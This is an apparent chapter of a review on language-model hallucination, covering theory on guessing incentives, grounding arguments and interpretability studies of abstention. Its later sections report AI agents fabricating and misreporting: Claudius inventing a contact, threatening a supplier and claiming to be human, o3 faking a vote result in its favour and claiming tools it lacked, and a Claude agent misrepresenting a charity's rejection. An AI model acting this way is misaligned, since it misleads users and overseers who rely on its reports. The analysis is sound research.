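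As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false entries rose from about 0% to about 50%. The increase was roughly linear, as the theory suggests, but half as steep as the rule requires for a perfectly calibrated model. Miscalibration, which the theorem subtracts, also rose. Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied with the type of model and data, so they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

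They also deliberately made models overconfident by repeating some training examples, sometimes as few as 5%. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy, a statistically significant effect in six of eight set-ups. The result supports the claim that a model can make fewer errors by giving up some calibration. The researchers found the same link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in training when they trained language models further on short biographies. Two of the theory's creators, Kalai and Vempala, reviewed the paper for the journal that published it in February 2026. Nobody has run a comparable test on a leading chatbot, which would require counting the facts in its training text.

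Invented references are harder to explain. Researchers publicise their papers, so most titles appear many times, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers. Errors should therefore be rare under the rule, yet models have often invented references, like the one on detritivores. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

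The more general theorem allows for such *poor models*. The researchers give the example of a trigram model, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two. After "out of", it cannot use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because that word is too far back. If the two cases are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

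A newer example is counting letters. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "two" or "three" each time. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes single letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

### Why post-training does not stop the guessing

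Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but released chatbots still guess. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked for context or said it did not know.

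The researchers say models guess because of how developers mark tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will make about 997 false statements but still score about three points on average, while a model that says "I don't know" each time will score zero.

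Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so a guess may also score higher than "I don't know" on this test.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. They choose a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

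c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence c is greater than the threshold t. A wrong answer loses one point at t = 0.5 and nine points at t = 0.9.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | t = 0.5, penalty 1 | t = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.50 |

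A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if the confidence threshold is below 60% and abstain if the threshold is above 60%. The threshold might be low for a pub quiz and high for a question about the safe load of a lift.

Which of two OpenAI models scores higher on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, depends on whether errors are penalized. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. Its successor, GPT-5-mini, answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, though it made more than three times as many errors. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

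The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. It had previously abstained on some questions it could answer correctly, so the ordinary test had understated its knowledge.

In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues added a simple safeguard to four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard reduced errors, but every model also gave fewer correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, and Grok 4's from 49% to 36%. When one point was deducted for each error, all four models scored higher with the safeguard. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the safeguard, even though it made the models more reliable.

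The experiment does not show that any developer has rejected a safeguard for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its frequent abstentions lowered its accuracy, so a developer can resist the incentive. Stating the marking scheme in the prompt did not stop the guessing. The researchers told the models that abstaining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which gives the same incentive as deducting three or nine points for an error. All four models abstained more, but without the safeguard they still scored below zero when marked with those deductions, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Training that rewards abstention might work better than an instruction, and a later section describes trials of such training.

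Students also bluff on exams marked this way, but exams are a small part of a person's education. Kalai and colleagues remark that people who make up birthdays in ordinary life are soon embarrassed, while developers judge language models mainly by exams.

### Must every model hallucinate?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the stronger claim that any model a computer can run will sometimes hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. The proof uses *diagonalisation*, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

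Suppose we number a list of models 0, 1, 2 and so on, and number all possible questions the same way. We can imagine a world in which the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong at least once. To make them wrong more often, we can let the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all models numbered up to and including that question's number. Model 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it, so it makes infinitely many errors.

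The weakness of this argument is that it defines the correct answers so that every model gets some wrong. Real facts, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, don't depend on what a model says. The proof shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but not that a model must be wrong about anything people ask in this one.

Xu and colleagues also give examples of real tasks that a model would fail at, such as listing every string of a given length made from two letters. There are over a quadrillion such strings of length 50, too many for any existing model to write out. But running out of time to finish a list is different from inventing a fact to fill a gap.

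*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) adds an example from computer science, the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case. A model that must always answer yes or no will therefore be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many errors, a programmer could correct them with a list of exceptions and so solve the halting problem.

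The usual reply is that a model does not have to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate because it uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for anything they don't cover. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

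Xu and colleagues accept part of this. Their formal definition allows each question only one correct answer, so "I don't know" would normally count as a hallucination, but in their discussion they agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult an outside source of knowledge, as many chatbots now do. They claim that a model will be wrong in some possible world if it answers any question that its training data did not cover.

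*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the proof but denies that it matters in practice. A model can fail on infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer, if users rarely ask those questions. Suppose half of the questions users ask are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and the share keeps halving with each added character. A model that fails on every question longer than 20 characters fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user's question is that long is less than one in a million.

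They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable training method, a developer can make the probability of hallucination as small as desired. They conclude that if a chatbot hallucinates often, the cause must be its data or its training, not the limit proved by the diagonal argument. But enough good data doesn't always exist. If nobody has written down the piano tuner's birthday, the model can't learn it from any amount of text, so it still has to abstain on such facts.

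Other theorists have found more severe worst cases. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a program that sees examples from an unknown set of strings and must produce new members of the set. For some collections of possible sets, an opponent who picks the set and the order of the examples can ensure that the program never produces a correct string. Like the diagonal argument, this result depends on an opponent trying to defeat the program, so it is a poor model of ordinary questions, such as a user asking for someone's birthday.

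### What the theory leaves out

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text is free of errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions resemble the training examples. Relaxing these assumptions would probably raise the error rate, so they do little to weaken a theorem about the minimum error rate.

Dividing statements into valid ones and errors is a more serious simplification. A biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that falsely accuses its subject of murder. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) proposes replacing the two categories with scores on several scales, which could distinguish a slip from a serious falsehood. The theory also leaves out context from outside the conversation. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones might be true but useless.

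The rule about single appearances concerns what a model has seen. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the amount a model can store is a separate limit. A model of fixed size can represent only a limited number of different sets of answers, so it must lose some details, and arbitrary ones such as dates are the hardest to compress. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) also attributes hallucination to the efficient use of limited space.

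The rule also does not explain semantic illusions, in which a model has learned a fact but fails to use it. A later section describes experiments on what happens inside models, which examine these errors more directly.

The theory does not explain insults. Kalai and colleagues group politeness with grammar and spelling, as a pattern that a model can learn from examples, unlike an arbitrary fact such as a person's birthday. One could count insults as errors, but the theorem requires training text without errors, and real training text contains plenty of abuse. A model that imitates this text well will sometimes be abusive because it has learned how people insult each other, rather than because it lacks a fact. The argument that exams reward guessing does not apply either, because insults do not earn points. When a chatbot falsely accuses an official of taking bribes, the theory can help explain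 why it guessed, but not why it guessed something so damaging.

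## The argument from lack of experience

One philosophical explanation proposed for both confabulation and inappropriate personal remarks is that a chatbot has nothing to check its words against, because it has never met a mayor, run an errand or lost a friend. This explanation combines three arguments with different premises.

| | Words | Evidence | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | learn many words together with the things they name | can compare a claim with what they have seen and done | learn from hurt, shame and correction what not to say |
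| Language models | learn words only from other words | have no memory of seeing or doing anything | have never felt hurt or shame |
| Linking premise | speakers get facts wrong if their words have no tie to things | speakers with nothing to compare a claim with cannot tell memory from invention | speakers who have never faced consequences have no reason to hold back |
| Fault it would explain | confabulation | confabulation, including baseless accusations | insults and other uncalled-for remarks |

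### Words and things

The argument about words goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each entry explains one unknown word with other unknown words, so the learner never learns what any of them refers to. Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and called this the *symbol grounding problem*. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates his point by saying that, without grounding, the meaning of a program's output is "parasitic" on the people who interpret it.

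Bender and Koller (2020) apply this argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can intend by it. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the wish that somebody open a window. Training text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that no amount of it can teach a model the intentions behind them.

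Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other castaway describes a coconut catapult and asks for improvements, it can only send stock praise, and when a bear attacks her, it cannot tell her how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

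Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, describe five levels of experience: small collections of text, the whole internet, perception, physical action and social life. They ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on internet text may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll, but somebody who has handled all three also knows how they compare in weight and texture. They also expected that a model trained on video would fail to predict whether a paper or a ceramic plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown one.

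Some of these predictions soon looked doubtful. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) pointed out that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They also reject the philosophical conclusion. Of five meanings of "grounding", they argue that the relevant one is reference, the connection between a word such as "Paris" and the city. Linking the word to a stored picture of Paris only connects one representation to another, so a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. They argue that training on human feedback can give even a text-only model the right connection to the world, though they don't claim that such a model has any conception of truth.

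The argument does little to explain confabulation, whoever is right about meaning. If a model's words refer to nothing, that is true of its correct statements as well as its false ones. A model that answers "Canberra" on one run and "Sydney" on the next has the same connection to Australia both times, so a lack of grounding cannot explain the difference. People can also say false things with words that are grounded. Bender and Koller note that speakers can be mistaken or dishonest about the world, and Henry was referring to real children when he said that his children were adopted.

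If missing perception were a major cause of factual errors, models trained on images should be noticeably better at answering questions about the physical world. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* with 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, such as whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. They compared four text-only models with versions extended to handle images. The extended versions scored 2.32 percentage points higher on average, and at most 3.4 points higher in any pair. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people.

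These models are now old, and the questions measured knowledge, not the tendency to invent facts. The small gain still suggests that text already contains much of what pictures would teach. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people blind from birth had learned about shape, texture and size partly from descriptions, although they had trouble sorting animals by colour. Unlike a text-only model, blind people can also touch and hear things.

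### Claims and evidence

The argument about evidence concerns what supports a statement, whatever its words mean. A person who says that a shop is closed may have just walked past and seen that it was. People forget where they learned most facts, but they can often tell that they never learned something, as Dalla Barba and La Corte's patients could when asked about 13 March 1985. Pretraining changes a model's parameters without recording which documents changed them, so when the model later states a fact, it cannot look up how many articles, if any, supported it.

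This argument fits the definition of confabulation well, since it covers claims without a basis. The argument could also explain why a chatbot's accusation against an innocent person is baseless, but not why the chatbot accused the person instead of complimenting them.

One objection is that people with a lifetime of experience also confabulate. The retired psychiatrist who left her therapy sessions to see patients had a false belief that drew on her real career. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings had made that choice moments earlier. Confabulation therefore does not require a lack of experience, and experience can even supply material for it.

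A defender of the argument can reply that these people were also cut off from the relevant evidence. Brain damage kept the psychiatrist from recognising that her memories were out of date, and the shoppers had no access to the process that made them choose. Like a chatbot, they made claims without comparing them with the facts, and a lack of experience is only one possible cause of that.

The premise that a model has nothing to compare its claims with is also too strong. Experiments in the next section show that models contain internal signals that partly separate questions they can answer correctly from questions they can't. A model may therefore make up an answer even when these signals provide some evidence that it is guessing.

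### A life the model has not had

Claims a chatbot makes about its own life test the argument about evidence better than the birthdays it invents for people. A person's real birthday might be somewhere in the training text, so a wrong answer could mean that the model stored it badly. That can't explain stories about the chatbot's own childhood or summer holiday, because it never had either. If the argument is right, chatbots should invent such experiences readily unless developers train them not to.

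Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, asked how often the conversations used in chatbot research contain claims that a machine could not truthfully make, such as "that movie made me cry". They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources and presented each reply as the words of "Robot R". Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether R could truthfully say it. Ratings differed little between participants who imagined a humanoid robot and those who imagined a chatbot on a phone. The researchers counted a reply as possible if its average and median ratings were both at least 3.

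| Source of the replies | Share judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|
| One-sentence character descriptions for chatbots | about half |
| Blender, a chatbot | about a third |
| Blender 2, often asked whether it was human | about a third |
| Small talk between paid volunteers | about 30% |
| Reddit | about 20% |
| Conversations about Wikipedia articles | about 14% |
| Sympathetic listening, and appeals for charity (two sources) | about 10% |
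| Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | almost none |

The study's headline figure is that people judged 20–30% of the replies in some common training sources impossible for a machine. *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023) repeats this as a finding about the output of "nine different systems". But only two of the nine sources, both from Blender, contain a chatbot's replies, and people wrote the rest. Better evidence about real systems comes from the one-third figure for Blender and from a 2021 study by Abercrombie and others, which found claims of human abilities or activities in a quarter of dialogue systems' responses.

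The human-written sources help explain where such claims come from. "That movie made me cry" may well have been true of the person who typed it, but it becomes false when a chatbot repeats it. A model can therefore learn to make false claims about itself from text that contains no false statements. Kalai and colleagues assume that a valid training statement remains valid when the model writes it, which isn't so for first-person sentences. Similarly, in the Wikipedia conversations, an article can support what a speaker says about volcanoes but not a remark about the speaker's trip to see one.

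The ratings are rough. Each question had only about four raters, all recruited through a paid survey site, and when the researchers read 215 of the raters' explanations, they found 80 unclear. The chatbots are also old, and developers now train their models to deny having a body. In a typical reply reprinted in *Mirages*, a model asked how sunshine feels begins by stating that an AI language model has no physical form. This is true, but the model learned to write it in training, just as Blender learned its false claims, and did not check whether it had a body.

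Newer models still make such claims, especially about their work. In 2025 Transluce, a laboratory that studies AI models, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and found 71 transcripts in which it falsely claimed to have run code on its own laptop. Transluce was looking for false claims of this kind, so the number does not show how often ordinary users would see one.

*Project Vend* describes a trial in which Anthropic and the safety-testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

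On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee objected that there was no such person, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed the contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

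Anthropic's employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send several emails to the company's security staff. Its notes described a meeting with them, which never took place, in which it learned that somebody had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After passing on this explanation, Claudius stopped claiming to be a person. The invented meeting, like Henry's story about adoption, reconciled an earlier invention with facts that other people had pointed out.

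The system prompt described Claudius as "a digital agent", but also as the owner of the business, and gave it a name, an email address and a home office. A human owner might well sign a contract in person or put on a blazer to meet customers. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how it ended.

### A human character or a bluff

One explanation for these claims is that the model is playing a human character. People wrote most of its training text, and the assistant it portrays does many human things, such as offering sympathy and helping with letters. A person who reports the result of a long calculation has usually run it on a computer, so claiming to have used a laptop is consistent with that character. A later section covers the wider theory that chatbots are characters.

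The rival explanation is that training has rewarded bluffing. Developers train reasoning models on many tasks and reward high-scoring answers, sometimes using another model as the grader. If the grader gives higher scores to answers that mention running the code, but cannot check whether the model ran it, training will make the claim more common.

A bluff should make an answer more convincing or its author look more successful, whereas a model playing a human might add details that help nobody. The claim about the laptop fits both explanations because it makes a calculation look more reliable. The claim about the blazer fits only the role-playing explanation, because it did not help Claudius and the customers knew at once that it was false. The same would be true if a chatbot claimed to have spent a weekend on a document it had received a minute earlier. Blender also supports the role-playing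 explanation, since it was trained to imitate conversations, not to impress a grader.

The AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies work on shared goals, provides some evidence of bluffing. Each agent has its own computer and internet access. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that o3 insisted it had a phone and could call venues for an event the agents were organising. When people in the chat asked for the result of a vote on whether o3 should stay in charge, it made up a result in its own favour. Another agent counted the votes and found nine of the 13 were against o3.

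Other inventions in the Village were both useful and typically human. While promoting a puzzle game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told a video channel's maker that it had followed the channel "for years". People who want a favour often write such things, so a model could have learned to do so by imitation, without being rewarded for flattery. Tekofsky found no case in which an agent stated in its written reasoning that it intended to lie and then did so. In its reasoning for one set of invented user numbers, the agent mentioned only that it needed figures that would show the game's relevance.

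Both explanations could be true, because a model could learn to claim it used a laptop by imitating people, and reward could make the claim more frequent. To test which matters more, researchers could give the same model tasks but no tools, before and after reward training, and count its claims of human experience. If reward is the main cause, training should increase the claims that make an answer more convincing but not the pointless ones.

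Such a bluff can still be a confabulation, because training can make a phrase more likely without giving the model any plan to deceive.

### When the evidence is available

Models often fail to use the evidence they have, so giving them images, tools or records would not fully solve the problem. For example, the news assistants in the European audit cited real web pages for claims that the pages did not contain.

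Researchers can test this directly with images by changing the image and seeing whether the answer changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this with models that answer medical questions about images. Between 68% and 74% of their responses included new claims about what the image showed. The worst results came from a model whose reinforcement learning had used images. In about 61% of its responses that included such a claim, the answer stayed the same whatever the image contained. The model had apparently learned how people write about medical images without learning to use the images themselves. This resembles o3's claim to have run code, though here the image was available.

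A survey, *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025), attributes such errors to patterns a model learns from text. As the reply gets longer, the model relies less on the image and more on the words it has already written. *PostAlign* (2025) tried to counter this by adding a component that links parts of the text to regions of the image. With the component, the model made fewer errors on a test of visual hallucination. Supplying an image may therefore be less useful than making the model tie its claims to parts of the image.

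Written records have the same weakness. In the AI Village, several Claude agents promoted an online tool that helps people find benefits they can claim. The charity Heifer International turned it down in two replies. Claude Opus 4.1 recorded the rejection in its notes, next to another agent's claim that the charity's response was "social proof" of the tool's value. Yet over dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 went on to describe the tool as one that Heifer had validated and was introducing worldwide.

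A model's notes can also turn an invention into a false memory. Tekofsky found that when o3 could not find real data, it often made up placeholder data, saved it, and later treated it as genuine. Claudius's notes included the security meeting that never happened. Unlike a person's memory, which usually begins with an event, an agent's "memory" may begin with a sentence the agent wrote, and the notes may not show whether that sentence describes a real event.

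Requiring a check seems to help more. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up published in December, describes a shop with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The first Claudius tended to offer low prices and optimistic delivery times without any research. New instructions made it look up both before replying, and it then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the most effective changes. The follow-up reports no new case of Claudius claiming to be human, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, so nobody can say which change was responsible.

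### Hurt, shame and correction

The argument about consequences is the most natural explanation for personal remarks. Bisk and colleagues describe a toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" and learns from the reaction how the word affects people. They add that the effect depends on the listener. "Don't be a fool!" may sound playful to most people but hurt somebody who struggled at school. A fixed set of texts cannot teach a model how a particular person will react, and Bisk and colleagues observed that the chatbots of 2020 often did not learn from individual conversations.

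A lack of consequences might contribute to some confabulation as well as to inappropriate personal remarks. Kalai and colleagues suggest that embarrassment teaches people not to guess. If so, a model that never feels embarrassed has one less reason to stop guessing.

However, a model can learn politeness from text, since books and websites are full of apologies, advice on tact and descriptions of how an insult felt. Neither Bing's chatbot nor ChatGPT had ever felt shame, so a lack of shame cannot explain why Bing's chatbot insulted people more readily. Being corrected by parents and teachers also does not reliably stop people from being abusive, since the people who wrote the abuse in the training text had been corrected too.

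Chatbots are also corrected in post-training, where a low rating makes similar replies less likely, much as a scolding might. This works whether or not the model feels anything. The main difference from childhood is that the ratings usually come from strangers or other models, and the replies they rate are not aimed at them. They can easily recognise that "Please die" is unacceptable, but are less likely to notice that cheerful praise will sound like mockery to a particular user of Comment Robert, or that somebody asking about dating in San Francisco will resent being told they are "not broken". The argument about consequences therefore explains tactless remarks better than openly abusive ones.

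*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examined how far models draw on what they have learned about feelings from text. The researchers gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. A separate model sorted the answers into categories, including emotions and inner states, social life, and word associations. The researchers then compared the pattern across words with data from people who had done the same task.

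The models produced more word associations than people did and fewer references to emotions and inner states. The best model's correlation with the human pattern was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Neither larger models nor models that could also handle images were reliably closer to people. In another task, models rated 751 nouns on scales that included emotion, and the best models' correlation with people was within about 0.1 of the correlation between people.

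The models could therefore judge the emotional side of a word when asked, but seldom mentioned it unprompted. They may similarly write an insult that they would recognise as hurtful if a user asked. Chlapanis and colleagues did not test this, and listing a word's associations is very different from talking to a person.

### What remains of the argument

The argument about evidence holds up best, though it no longer depends on a lack of experience. Henry had a lifetime of experience, and Claude Opus 4.1 had an accurate note about the charity's refusal, but both made false claims. The argument is now that a chatbot can finish a sentence without checking it against the evidence, even when it has the evidence. Explaining why it fails to check requires looking inside the model.

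If this version of the argument is right, false claims should be especially common on subjects where the model has no evidence, such as its own body and past. Training a model to deny having a body should remove many of those claims but do little to reduce invented facts about other people, because the model learns to give the denial only on that one subject.

The argument also predicts that requiring agents to use records will help more than only giving them access. Researchers could test this by asking three groups of agents what they did during a task. The first group would have no log of its actions, the second would have the log in view, and the third would have to quote the log entry that supports each claim. If access is enough, the second and third groups should be equally accurate. If agents make false claims because they don't check them against the record, the third group should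 make fewer than the second. The argument makes no prediction about plain insults, since an agent can quote its log correctly and still insult the user.

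## Experiments on what happens inside a model when it fabricates

A language model calculates each token it writes, and anyone with a copy of the model can record and alter that calculation. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its *activations*, and passes it through a series of *layers* that each add to those numbers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in several of these experiments, has 26 layers and keeps 2,304 numbers for each token. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from one token's list to another's, and thousands of *neurons* each add a fixed pattern of numbers in an amount that depends on the text.

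To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict something from them, such as whether the coming answer will be false. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model might not use it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the reply changes. In *steering*, they choose a direction, which is a pattern across the whole list, and add a multiple of it:

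new activations = old activations + α × direction

A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model, so careful studies also try random directions of the same size.

Researchers usually evaluate a detector of false answers by its AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

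### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns have a recognisable meaning. One appeared almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

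Steering showed that these patterns affect the model's behavior. When the researchers added the "unknown" pattern, Gemma 2 2B declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it also declined a question about a famous basketball player. When they added the "known" pattern, it made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. Attention heads in the later layers normally retrieve facts from the last token of a name. The "unknown" pattern made them attend to the name less, so they retrieved fewer facts. The researchers had found both patterns using the pretrained model, but developers teach models to decline such questions only in post-training, so post-training seems to reuse an existing signal.

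Researchers later traced a similar process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, by asking it which sport a person plays. Any question activates a group of "can't answer" patterns, so the model declines by default. The name Michael Jordan activates patterns for familiar names, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". Nothing suppresses the group when the model is asked about Michael Batkin, a name it does not recognise, so it apologises. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name patterns for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

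This switch can misfire because it responds to the name rather than to the fact the user wants. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it said it didn't know. Karpathy's name had activated the familiar-name patterns weakly, but enough to hold back "can't answer", and the model then produced a plausible title. When the experimenters suppressed the familiar-name patterns, it declined to answer.

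The misfire helps account for invented references, which the statistical theory left unexplained. It could also explain why ChatGPT invented a lawsuit against Mark Walters, whose name was familiar from his radio work, but nobody has published a trace of the model's computation for that answer.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. A trace made with the same method suggested that it had guessed the answer, which would make the claim a confabulation like o3's story about its laptop.

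But the account is incomplete. To change Claude's answers, the researchers had to make the patterns much stronger than they naturally were, and switching on the unfamiliar-name patterns did not stop Claude from answering the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also used a large change, about twice the size of the activations.

### Disputes about the mechanism

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a newer model, Gemma 4 12B. Without steering, the model declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes. Steering away from familiarity raised this to 100%. When steered towards familiarity, the model declined no questions about unknown or invented athletes. Among well-known athletes, the unsteered model mainly declined questions about those with a weaker familiarity signal, so the signal is a matter of degree.

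In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) got much less control from a similar signal. They asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer on, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But steering with the average difference between the groups made the model decline less often, and amplifying a pattern for unrecognised names up to 50 times had no effect on refusals. The directions that detected invented names were nearly at right angles to the one that produced refusals. When the researchers rotated their detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, the model declined 73% of questions about obviously invented names and 60% of those about plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It wrongly declined about 2% of questions about real things.

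Two teams got surprisingly different results from the same small model, perhaps because they intervened at different layers. Ferrando and colleagues found their best patterns in the middle layers, while the pattern that Galeone and colleagues amplified came from layer 22 of 26, which may have been too late to affect how the model looks up facts. Either way, a model can contain a signal that perfectly identifies invented names and still answer questions about them.

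In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what outweighs such signals. They gave ten open models questions that had no definite answer or came with a passage lacking the necessary information. Just before each reply, they compared the model's scores for the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an admission of ignorance. In 97.6% of cases, the higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer. On average, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

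They then used an optimisation procedure to find the attention heads and groups of neurons that mattered to this choice, typically about 5% of the total. The parts favouring an answer were concentrated in earlier layers. When a model correctly abstained, the balance usually shifted towards abstention only in the last fifth of the layers. When it failed to abstain, this late shift was too weak. Amplifying the parts that favour abstention by up to three times reduced unwarranted answers by about a third, but the models also declined more questions they could have answered (41.5%, up from 32%).

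Claude 3.5 Haiku starts with a tendency to refuse, which a familiar name suppresses, whereas these models start with a tendency to answer and the tendency to abstain appears late. The two accounts may describe different situations, since Nguyen and colleagues mostly tested missing information rather than unfamiliar names. The difference could also come from how the companies trained their models.

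Models also fabricate more often about some kinds of fact than others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up people, companies, stars and buildings, using 15 kinds of fact. A kind of fact is more *linear* the better one simple formula can turn the model's representation of a thing into its representation of the answer. The country of a landmark is strongly linear, and the head of a company is less so. The more linear the kind of fact, the more often the models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. A possible explanation is that a formula that works for any real landmark also produces a country for one that does not exist, such as "Tedoso Hall", which a model placed in the United States. Lu and colleagues have not tested this explanation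 by changing the models' activations, so other differences between the kinds of fact could be responsible.

### Hallucination neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for individual neurons that predict false answers. In six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, they compared neuron activity during correct and false answers to trivia questions. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to tell the two apart with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of randomly chosen neurons. These neurons already predicted false answers in the pretrained models, which fits the theory that guessing starts in pretraining.

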